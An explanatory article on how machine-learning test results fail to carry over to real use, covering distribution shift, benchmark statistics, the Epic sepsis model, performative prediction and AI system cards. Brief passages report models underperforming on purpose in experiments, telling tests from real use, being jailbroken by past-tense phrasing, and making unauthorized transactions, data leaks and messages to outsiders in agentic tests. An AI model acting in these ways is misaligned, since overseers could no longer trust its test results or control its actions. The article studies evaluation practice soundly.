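# Documenting how evaluation conditions differ from the real-world use of machine learning systems

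## What a test result covers and why its conditions are recorded

A machine learning system is software that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Before releasing a system, its developer tests it and reports a score. The test uses particular data, settings and people, and these never exactly match the circumstances in which customers later use the system. Documenting evaluation conditions means recording how the test differed from real use, so that buyers, operators and regulators can judge how far the score still applies. The practice covers predictive systems, such as software that estimates a hospital patient's risk of infection, and general-purpose language models, which answer questions, write text and code, and carry out tasks on a computer.

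To test a predictive system, a developer usually gathers examples with known answers, such as X-rays that specialists have already diagnosed, and splits them in two. The system learns from one part only. The developer then runs the finished system on the other part and counts how often the output matches the known answer. Testing a language model requires more decisions, because many questions have no single right answer. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) uses the term "evaluation protocol" for the full set of decisions: which questions to include, how to word them for the model, how to query it and how to mark the answers. Another language model often does the marking.

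Any of these decisions can change the score, and so can a change of version. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives results for two versions of a toxic-comment classifier that had the same product name. Version 1 performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 treated such terms far more evenly. A score applies to one system under one set of conditions, and readers who do not know those conditions cannot tell what was measured. When the US standards agency NIST invited comments in early 2026 on draft guidance for benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), it wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were only beginning to emerge.

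### Conditions, differences and gaps

*Evaluation conditions* are all the circumstances of a test: the data, the system version and its settings, the people involved, the measure of success and the date. *Deployment conditions* are the corresponding circumstances when the system is in everyday use.

A hypothetical company builds a camera system that reads the address labels on parcels. It tests the system on 10,000 photographs, 9,000 taken in good light and 1,000 in poor light. The system reads 98% of the well-lit labels correctly and 80% of the dim ones, so its overall accuracy is 96.2%. The company advertises that figure and sells the system to depots that sort parcels at night under weak lamps. The company is the *developer*, which builds and tests the system, and each depot is a *deployer*, which uses it.

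A *known difference* is a mismatch between evaluation and deployment conditions for which the developer has evidence. The company has such evidence once it learns the depots' working hours, because one in ten test photographs was dim and nearly all photographs taken at night will be. The *gap* is the effect of the differences on results, calculated as the result in use minus the result in the test. If every label at a depot is dim, and about as dim as those in the dim test photographs, the system will read about 80% of labels and the gap will be 80 − 96.2 = −16.2 percentage points.

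A difference is between the conditions of the test and those of actual use, while a gap is between the results, and a developer can find either one without the other. If the test parcels were brown and the depots handle grey ones, there is a known difference, but no gap if the system reads both equally well. If a depot manager finds one label in five misread and nobody can explain it, the gap is clear but its cause is unknown. A gap can also mean better results in use than in the test, for instance if the developer filled the test with torn and smudged labels that depots rarely see. A phone call to a customer can reveal a difference, but measuring a gap requires results from actual use and correct answers to check them against.

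Some differences between test and use will remain whatever the developer does, so they need to be written down. The International Network recommends testing under the conditions of use "as far as is practical", and uses the term *external validity* for whether test results hold in the real world. But the same guidance asks evaluators to keep results comparable between models and to control costs, and both aims can make a test less realistic. Some differences are deliberate. For a model that will serve a uniform workforce, Mitchell and colleagues suggest one test set that matches the workforce and another of people on whom the model may perform worse, such as children and the elderly. The number of settings can also make a full match impossible, as a company with forty customers cannot match all forty depots in one test.

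### From a good score to a working system

A depot manager who reads "96.2%" and concludes "it will work here" is making several inferences at once. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) separates these inferences, starting from a sample of 200 papers published between 2017 and 2021 at leading conferences on language processing, computer vision and medical imaging. Of the 195 papers that evaluated a machine learning model, 175 used test data from the same source as the training data, much as if the parcel company had set aside some of its own photographs for testing. Only 53 used test data of another kind (some papers did both), and 26 gave error bars.

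Most researchers had a fair reason for this, because they wanted to know which learning method was better, and test data of the same kind as the training data serve that purpose well. Hutchinson and colleagues call such evaluations learner-centric. A buyer needs an application-centric evaluation, which predicts what will happen when the model is used in a workplace with its own people and machinery. Problems arise when a developer relies on a learner-centric evaluation for a product. The reasoning is less dated than the counts, which describe research papers from before chat assistants became widespread and never described products.

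Hutchinson and colleagues identified six assumptions that together reduce the question "is this model fit for this use?" to "what share of the test did the model get right?". In the table, X stands for the inputs (photographs), Y for the right answers (the true addresses), Ŷ for the system's outputs and U for usefulness. Lowercase letters refer to a single case, and a prime mark (′) refers to the test data. The last column applies each assumption to the parcel system.

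| Assumption | What remains to measure | What it can hide at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Only the consequences of using the system matter | U(model + surroundings) | The company photographed customers' parcels without asking them |
| Inputs, outputs and right answers can stand in for the whole workplace | U(Ŷ, X, Y) | Sorters come to trust the machine and stop glancing at labels |
| Inputs stop mattering once the system has produced its output | U(Ŷ, Y) | Nobody breaks the score down by light, and the 80% vanishes into the 96.2% |
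| One number captures the effect on each person, and an average the effect on everyone | average of U(ŷ, y) | A late catalogue and late medicine count the same |
| All errors are equally bad | P(ŷ = y), the share correct in use | An unreadable label costs a sorter five seconds; a misread postcode sends the parcel to another city |
| The test data give a good estimate for the data in use | P(ŷ′ = y′), the share correct in the test | Nine test photographs in ten had good light |

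Only the last row concerns the mix of data, which is where most people look first. A developer who rebalances the photographs for night work has addressed that assumption but may still be making the other five. Hutchinson and colleagues observe that some robustness tests address only the mix of data. The rows also interact. If the company had kept the results for good and poor light separate, a night depot could have spotted its problem from the existing test, without new photographs.

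These assumptions can still hold in some cases. If misread labels all cost about the same to correct, treating errors as equal does little harm. Hutchinson and colleagues accept that evaluators may not always be able to avoid every assumption, but ask them to acknowledge and examine the ones they make. A written record is the natural place to do this.

### The "evaluation gap" in general-purpose AI

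The inference is even harder for a language model, because it is not used at a single depot. Millions of people bring it tasks that its developer never listed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. This term is broader than the gap defined above, because it refers to a weakness of current testing as a whole, whereas −16.2 points is a gap for one system at one place.

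Many benchmarks mismeasure the ability they are named for. In a multiple-choice test, a model can reach the right option by a shortcut, which inflates its score, and in experiments some models have scored below their real ability. If a model trained on the test questions, a high score may reflect memorization. These errors can occur even when test conditions match those of real use, so comparing the two sets of conditions will not always reveal them.

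Even a sound benchmark score may fail to predict behaviour in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models further to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false belief or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. The usual benchmarks missed these errors, but the researchers were able to measure them, so a suitable test can catch them. Bengio and colleagues also cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. This shows that such answers occur in practice, but not how often.

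Finally, no developer can foresee every way a general-purpose model will fail. For example, researchers got past some models' safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. This limits what documentation can achieve, since a developer cannot record a difference nobody has noticed. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so being tested is itself a condition that can alter the result.

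Test results can overstate or understate what a system can do. Bengio and colleagues find that tests in controlled settings often overstate how useful a system will be in practice. The International Network also warns that an evaluator who queries a model under default settings can miss abilities that a more skilful user would bring out. Overestimates matter more to a buyer, while underestimates matter more to someone judging whether a model could assist a cyberattack.

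### Where developers record the differences, and for whom

Today's documents grew out of older engineering practices. Makers of electronic components publish datasheets that give a part's performance under various test conditions, and in 2018 Timnit Gebru and others adapted the idea for datasets. Mitchell and colleagues then proposed the model card, a one- or two-page record of a trained model's intended uses, test results and limits. They compared it with TRIPOD, a 2015 reporting guideline for prediction models in medicine. They also pointed to car safety, where engineers introduced crash-test dummies with female proportions only after researchers had found that women were more likely to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. *Knowledge Cards* (2026) describes the later development of data cards, IBM's AI FactSheets and system cards, which extended the coverage to trustworthiness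 and the risks of deployment.

From the start, model cards came close to recording how evaluation conditions differ from real-world use. Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to list both the *relevant factors*, which are likely to affect performance, and the *evaluation factors*, for which the card reports results, and to explain any mismatch. Their sample card for a smile detector lists lighting, humidity and camera type as relevant but gives results only by gender and age group, because the public dataset had no labels for the other factors. Readers can tell from the card that it doesn't report performance in dim rooms separately, but not how much dim lighting would affect performance.

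A system card covers more than the model because, as *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) explains, models are only one part of an AI system and developers keep changing the parts around them. In the parcel system, the model turns a photograph into an address, but the system also includes the camera, the lamp and the rule that passes doubtful labels to a human sorter. If a depot fits a weaker lamp, its results may get worse even though the model card is still correct. In *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) cover only datasets and models. They leave whole systems to future work because they judge documentation practice at that level less mature.

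Besides the published cards, a developer keeps a *development record*, the documents about how it built and tested the system. These include internal test reports for engineers, compliance staff and the managers who decide on release. A developer prepares a fuller set of documents, called a technical file, for a regulator, and may give large customers or business partners something similar under contract. Anyone can read model cards and system cards, including people whom the system's decisions affect. Amironesei and Dunietz expect that internal documents will often be the most thorough, that those for customers, partners and regulators will typically come next, and that public ones will contain the least detail. Developers leave things out to protect trade secrets and personal data, to avoid helping attackers, and to keep the text readable. For readability, Partnership on AI's *Suggested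 Documentation Sections for Models* also advises less technical detail where the main readers are users of a consumer product.

Developers also differ in what they publish. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared recent documents from Google, xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic and found major differences in scope, depth and emphasis. Across 100 model cards, technical categories appeared more than 90% of the time, while categories critical to safety often appeared in fewer than half. Those figures count only whether a topic is present, so a single vague sentence could qualify. Mitchell and colleagues conceded early on that a card's accuracy depends on its makers' honesty. But an honest card can still leave out what a reader needs. The parcel company could keep the split between 98% and 80% in its internal report and publish only the 96.2%. Every figure on the card would be true, but a night depot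 couldn't learn from it that one label in five may go wrong.

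## How the data in use differ from the test data

How far a test score carries over to a new place depends on which part of the data has changed.

As before, X is an input and Y is the right answer. The *joint distribution* P(X, Y) describes how often each pairing of input and answer occurs. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the joint distribution in the test and the one in use. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* that definitions vary. They define the shift between training data and the data in use, while some other authors compare training data with test data. Anyone reading a test score needs the comparison between the test data and the data in use.

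The joint distribution splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(Y) × P(X given Y)

P(Y given X) is the probability of each answer for a particular input, and P(X given Y) is the distribution of inputs among cases with a particular answer. The usual types of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

| What changes | What stays the same | A plain case | What carries over from the test |
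|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs, P(X): *covariate shift* | P(Y given X) | More parcels arrive in dim light, but each label still means the same address | Accuracy for each kind of input |
| How common each answer is, P(Y): *label shift* | P(X given Y) | More patients have flu in winter, but flu looks the same as in summer | The share of ill patients the system flags, and the share of healthy ones it clears |
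| The relation, P(Y given X): *concept shift* | Perhaps P(X) | The postal service redraws its districts, so an unchanged label now belongs to another depot | Very little, until someone collects new right answers |

Real changes rarely fit only one type of shift. In winter, a patient with a cough is more likely to have flu than in summer, so P(Y given X) changes as well as P(Y). Label shift means only that flu patients, as a group, have the same mix of symptoms as before.

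The relation between inputs and labels can also change because people disagree about the right label. Gruber and colleagues describe survey researchers who sort people's descriptions of their jobs into standard categories. Experts from different institutes chose the same category for 57% of the descriptions. Two experts from the same institute agreed on about 71% or 84%, depending on the institute. A model trained on one institute's choices would therefore be less accurate at another, even if the respondents wrote the same words.

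### Reweighting a test score

Suppose the parcel company also sells a handheld reader and tests it on the same mix of photographs, nine in ten of them well lit. The reader gets 95% of the well-lit labels and 70% of the dim ones right, so the test result is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5%. To forecast the result at a depot where 30% of labels are dim, the company keeps the two accuracies but weights them by the depot's mix: 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 70 = 87.5%. At a depot where half the labels are dim, the forecast is 82.5%. The expected gaps from the test result are −5 and −10 percentage points. With any number of groups, the forecast is each group's share in use times its test accuracy, summed over all groups.

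This is legitimate if the company knows the result for each group and those results are stable. Knowing the results takes enough cases in each group. With 1,000 dim photographs, the 70% has a margin of error from chance alone of about 3 points either way, compared with about 20 points for 20 photographs. Stability is harder to check, because the kind of photographs in a group can change even if its name doesn't. If the company took its dim photographs at dusk, and the depot's dim labels are also blurred by a fast conveyor belt, the 70% does not apply. Splitting the groups more finely helps but leaves fewer photographs in each. Gruber and colleagues add that finding every factor that matters takes detailed knowledge of the field, and that in practice nobody can build a model that includes them all.

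Reweighting fails when a group is absent from the test data, because the group's share is multiplied by an unknown score. Gruber and colleagues imagine a photographer who trains an animal classifier on pictures from European cities, including some of zoo elephants and giraffes, and then takes it on safari. The classifier has a fair basis for labelling elephants, though it may label them less reliably than cats because it has seen fewer of them, but it has no basis for labelling zebras, which it has never seen.

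The developer can still put bounds on the depot's accuracy. Suppose a tenth of the parcels at the first depot have handwritten labels, the test included none, and the reader is 87.5% accurate on the other parcels, as before. The depot's accuracy is then between 79%, if the reader gets every handwritten label wrong, and 89%, if it gets every one right. That is a wide range for a manager to plan around, but reporting it is more honest than reporting 87.5%.

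### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Nobody can work out such weights for a general-purpose language model, because its uses are open-ended. Evaluators often treat the questions in a benchmark as a sample of something larger. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) separates two quantities that evaluators tend to report as one. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. *Generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential questions similar to those.

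Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have the same estimate but very different uncertainty. If a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly and would give the same answers on every rerun, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, with no uncertainty. But if the 200 questions are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, another draw could have been easier or harder. The standard error of the generalized accuracy is then √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 74% to 86%.

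Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three common benchmarks. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's *New Report* (2026), which summarizes the work. A buyer who picks the higher-scoring model of such a pair may be choosing it because the benchmark's questions happened to favor it. Keller and colleagues also demonstrate a regression method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates both how hard each question is and how able each language model is. It gives narrower intervals but makes more assumptions, some of which an evaluator can check. It can also reveal differences that an average hides. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judgements of whether an argument is valid. Compared with their results on the arguments, their results on any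 one table problem were more consistent, but varied more from one table problem to the next.

Even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark. Its interval accounts for the chance selection of the test questions from a pool of similar ones. One of the three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, has difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology. A tenant who pastes in half a rental contract and asks whether the landlord can keep the deposit is asking a question outside that pool. More reruns and better statistics will narrow the interval, but it still won't cover the tenant's question. The pool of similar questions is an evaluation condition too, and someone has to compare it with what users ask.

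### Prevalence and the meaning of a positive result

In medicine, the mix of ill and healthy people often matters most. A test's *sensitivity* is the share of ill people it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of healthy people it clears. Suppose both are 90%. On a ward of 1,000 patients where 30% are ill, the test flags 270 of the 300 ill patients and 70 of the 700 healthy ones. Of these 340 positive results, 79% are right, a share called the *positive predictive value*. On a ward of the same size where 3% are ill, the test flags 27 of the 30 ill patients and 97 of the 970 healthy ones, so its positive predictive value is only 22%.

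Overall accuracy is 90% on both wards, so a hospital that checks only accuracy would not notice that the share of alarms that are false had risen from one in five to nearly four in five.

This calculation assumes pure label shift, in which ill patients look the same on both wards and so do healthy ones. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why this assumption often fails. Most diseases range from mild to severe, and a test makes most of its mistakes on people near the line between ill and healthy. Where a disease is rarer, a larger share of ill people tends to be near that line, so a test that performed well among hospital patients will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity in a general practice.

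Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. A study compared 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from its orthopaedic clinic, and found sensitivity and specificity of 97%. A family doctor whose patients have a 10% rate of infection would calculate from these results that a positive test is right 78% of the time. A second study, in a general population with the same 10% rate, found 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity, which means a positive test is right only 50% of the time. The doctor's estimate was too high, even though it correctly accounted for prevalence, because the first study had compared clear cases with people who plainly had something else. Usher-Smith and colleagues also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, which found that sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with prevalence in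 one of every three.

### The Epic sepsis model in different hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US maker of electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually grade such models by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

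*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them, and the model's AUROC was 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. By those counts, about one alerted patient in eight had sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* later pooled studies covering 922,754 cases and found a similar AUROC of 0.65, with large differences between sites.

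Several differences acted together here. The first was in how sepsis was labeled. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the Michigan team said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which the team thought imprecise. The patients also differed. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The model also took antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects infection already, so a model can score well by relying on the doctor's judgment.

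In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses a different algorithm and can be tuned on a hospital's own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems after each had tuned and installed it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's internal results of 0.83 to 0.86. The old version's AUROC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. To compare the sites, the researchers set the alert threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

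| Health system | Share of encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Specificity | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

Adjusting for prevalence alone would not have accurately predicted how the model performed when moving from one of these systems to another. A planner at MetroHealth who combined Michigan's sensitivity and specificity with MetroHealth's lower sepsis rate would have expected about 6% of alerted patients to have sepsis, but 20% did. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections acquired outside hospital, which are more common at MetroHealth and Emory, than those that develop in hospital among people with complex illnesses. The score needed to catch 60% of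 cases also varied, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold would have caught a different share of cases.

The table excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without an available blood count, because the model gives no reliable prediction in that hour without one. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. The model gives no warning for them, and its AUROC does not reflect these missed cases.

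All four systems had tuned the model, so their results do not show how it performs as delivered. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the untuned version on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. Using each patient's highest score, they found an AUROC of 0.86, and 14.5% of alerted patients had sepsis. The spectrum effect was clear across age groups. Specificity was 99.2% in patients under 34 but 67.8% in those over 69. The share of alerts that were correct was also lower in the older group (14% against 23%), even though sepsis was ten times as common there (7.0% against 0.7%), which by itself should raise that share.

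Tuttle and colleagues then graded each prediction separately by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC dropped to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. The patient-level method uses each patient's highest score, taken from the eight hours before sepsis for those who developed it and from the whole stay for everyone else. A nurse looking at an alert cannot select scores this way, because it requires knowing whether the patient will develop sepsis.

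An Epic spokesperson replied to the meta-analysis in a statement quoted by the reporter Anuja Vaidya, saying that most of its studies concerned first-generation models and that advice to validate and customize locally matched what Epic tells customers. The first point is fair, and the new version is clearly better, but Epic counted more than 100 organizations still using the original in August 2025.

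### When predictions change the data

The system itself can also change the data, because people act on its predictions and their actions can alter the outcomes it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions *performative*. Their main example is a bank that judges an applicant likely to default, charges a higher interest rate, and so makes default more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, note that predictions can also make themselves false. If a traffic service reports that a road is clear, for example, drivers fill it.

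The loan example can produce more than one type of shift. In *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (2024), the extra defaults count as label shift because the share of defaulters rises. Borrowers who adjust their profiles to get a better score from the model instead change P(X given Y), the distribution of features among good risks and among bad risks.

Perdomo and colleagues write θ for the settings of a model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying it. An ordinary test measures the model's average error on old data, which some earlier model or policy φ helped to produce. The error in use is the error on D(θ). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split it into two parts:

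error of θ on D(θ) = error of θ on D(φ) + [error of θ on D(θ) − error of θ on D(φ)]

The first term is the test result. If nothing else differs, the bracketed term is the gap between the test result and the model's performance in use. The developer has no data from D(θ) until the model is in use.

This loan example, with invented numbers, is adapted from a biased-coin model by Perdomo and colleagues. Among past applicants who looked risky, 70% defaulted. The bank's model learns to predict 70% for such applicants, which is exactly right on the old data. The bank then raises their interest rates, and each percentage point by which the prediction exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to the default rate. A prediction of 70% therefore adds 4 points, and 74% default. After retraining, the model predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. With further retraining, the numbers settle at 75%, where prediction and outcome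 agree. Perdomo and colleagues call this *performative stability*, and prove that retraining reaches it if the error measure is well behaved and the data respond only mildly to changes in the model. Otherwise, retraining may never settle.

A stable model does not necessarily have the smallest error. If the bank predicted 83%, about 77% would default. The prediction would be further off than before, but the average squared error would fall slightly, from 0.188 to 0.183, because the outcomes would vary less. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. The model scores better because it has made people easier to predict, so a low error in use does not prove that the borrowers are better off.

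A medical model can seem to get worse because doctors act on its alerts. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would otherwise develop sepsis, and doctors prevent 20 of those cases. The records will show 20 correct alerts instead of 40. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When a model raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, its measured sensitivity was off by about 40% and its positive predictive value by about 65%, although the model had not changed. Their proposed correction recovered the true figures in simulation, but it requires a sound estimate of how well the treatment works, with no important unmeasured differences between treated and untreated patients.

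Alerts can also inflate a score. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompted those orders, it could help cause the case to be counted as sepsis, and the alert would then be scored as correct. This could also favour the new version over the old in their comparison, because staff received only the new version's alerts. The distortion is probably modest, since the researchers found that sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels and every site had used sepsis alerts before. At Tufts, the model ran in silent mode, with its scores hidden from the clinical teams, and still reached 0.86 by the patient-level method, which supports this reading.

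More troublingly, a model can harm patients and keep its good score. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients. It builds a model that predicts survival from the tumour's growth rate, and treats only those predicted to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients whom radiotherapy would have helped. They die sooner, as predicted, and the model separates patients with short and long survival even better than before.

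van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simplified setting with a single yes-or-no patient feature, that if a model's stated probabilities are correct both before and after deployment, its use has changed no outcomes. Either doctors treated everyone as they would have anyway, or they changed treatment only where it made no difference. For a model meant to improve treatment, then, a gap of zero can be a bad sign. To find out whether patients benefit, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly giving some caregivers access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the rest.

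## How the deployed system, its users and its goals differ from the test setup

Suppose the parcel company tests its system on photographs of a depot's own parcels, taken in the depot's own light. The depot can still get a different result, for reasons that comparing the test photographs with the depot's would not reveal. The company may have tested the model alone, while the depot adds a rule that sends doubtful labels to a human sorter. The sorters may overrule correct readings. The company also counted correctly read labels, while the manager cares whether the vans leave on time.

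### Safeguards and settings

A *configuration* is an exact model version together with its instructions, tools, safeguards and settings. In a chat product, the developer usually puts standing instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation. The developer may also run classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones. A model can be tested with or without these parts.

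OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers what was then the company's most capable broadly released model. The main safety tests use conversations modelled on difficult examples from real traffic, built around cases that OpenAI's existing models were still handling badly. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards that surround the model in its products. Both choices should make Astra look worse than it is in everyday use, and OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

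OpenAI has good reasons to test this way. Safeguards can fail, so it wants the model to behave acceptably on its own. Recent models had also come close to full marks on its older, easier tests, and hard cases make it easier to distinguish better models from worse ones. But a school can't use results from hard cases to estimate how often a pupil will get a harmful answer. The tests for users under 18 also rely on some of the hardest examples, though they are closer to real use in one respect, because OpenAI left the protections for that age group switched on. The teenage and adult scores therefore come from different configurations.

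OpenAI ran one kind of test both with and without the *confirmation policy* that users of its products get by default. This policy is a set of instructions telling the model when to stop and ask for approval, for instance before a purchase. In the test, models did office tasks involving email, web browsing and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions that invited mistakes. The table gives the share of bad outcomes with and without the policy for Astra and for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

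| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate but barely changed Astra's, so no single correction converts a score without the policy into a score with it. The policy also narrowed the gap between the models, from Sol going wrong about 5.5 times as often as Astra to about 2.7 times as often. A customer deciding whether to pay for the newer model would want the 2.7 figure if it uses OpenAI's own products. The 5.5 figure is closer to the situation of a customer that builds its own agent and writes no such instructions.

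On Astra's launch page, OpenAI reports that Astra caused fewer misaligned outcomes than any other frontier model it tested. To compare companies' models fairly, OpenAI ran them all on the same generic software, without the confirmation policy or the automatic review of risky commands that its users normally get. OpenAI disclosed that it had chosen comparability over realism in this way. The ranking is informative, but few of OpenAI's own users will have this set-up.

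Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, covers one set of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) released in two forms. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access. Anthropic had to choose between these configurations for every test, and each section of the card names the one it used.

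The cybersecurity results would be badly misleading without that label. In one test, Mythos had to turn known crashes in the Firefox 147 browser into working attacks, and it succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. When a member of the public asks Fable to do the same, the older Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead, because Fable's classifiers flag such requests and, on most interfaces, pass them to that model. Anthropic therefore expects Fable to perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on these tasks and reports no separate scores for Fable. The target was also easier to attack than a real browser, because the test left out the sandbox and other defences that normally contain an attack on Firefox.

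So 98% is too high an estimate of what Fable's public users can do. It overstates the risk of criminal misuse. It also overstates how much help a security engineer would get with legitimate work, since Anthropic expects the classifiers to keep blocking some harmless requests.

Smaller settings also affect results. When Anthropic tested the model on its chat site, claude.ai, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. A company that connects to the model directly and writes its own instructions may not get that improvement. In another cybersecurity test, Mythos completed an average of 11.80 of the 16 steps towards a full attack in one uninterrupted attempt. When the testing software prompted it to continue each time it stopped early, the average rose to 12.61. An evaluator who left out that prompt would have slightly underestimated what a persistent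 attacker could achieve.

A product name isn't enough to identify the configuration either. Anthropic describes Mythos in one passage of the card as having more permissive safeguards than Fable, and in another as having none. It adds that it switched the safeguards off for the cybersecurity tests, which readers need to know to identify the configuration tested.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

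In April 2025, a public dispute arose because the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had entered on the LMArena leaderboard was not the one that anyone could download. On this leaderboard, people see two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the one they prefer. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized its entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, to appeal to human voters. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, in which the entry consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). The downloadable version, which LMArena added later, ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o.

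Meta had a partial defence. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions, and the entry's name included the word "Experimental". Meta said it tries out many versions and had optimized this one for chat. But nothing alerted readers that the results did not apply to the model they could download, so the label, though accurate, was of almost no use to a programmer choosing a model. LMArena has since changed its policies.

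Configuration is the easiest of these differences to find before release, because the developer chooses both the test settings and the product settings. Meta knew it had entered one version and released another. OpenAI could measure the effect of its confirmation policy by running the tests with and without it. But a developer can't easily know how other companies will build on its model. For those who test such products, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends accessing the product as a user would, with the same tools, filters and memory of earlier sessions in place. Testers also need to look for different failures. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot built on it may invent a refund policy. The deployer is usually better placed to run this test than the developer,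 but it needs the developer's record to know which safeguards were on during the original test.

### The people who use the system

In 2020 Emma Beede and colleagues at Google described how a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease worked when nurses used it in Thai clinics. The system had matched specialists in earlier studies. In the clinics it rejected about a fifth of the nurses' photographs as too poor to grade, partly because many rooms could not be made dark enough. Slow internet connections also delayed the results. Someone who spent a morning in one of the clinics before the launch could have noticed both problems.

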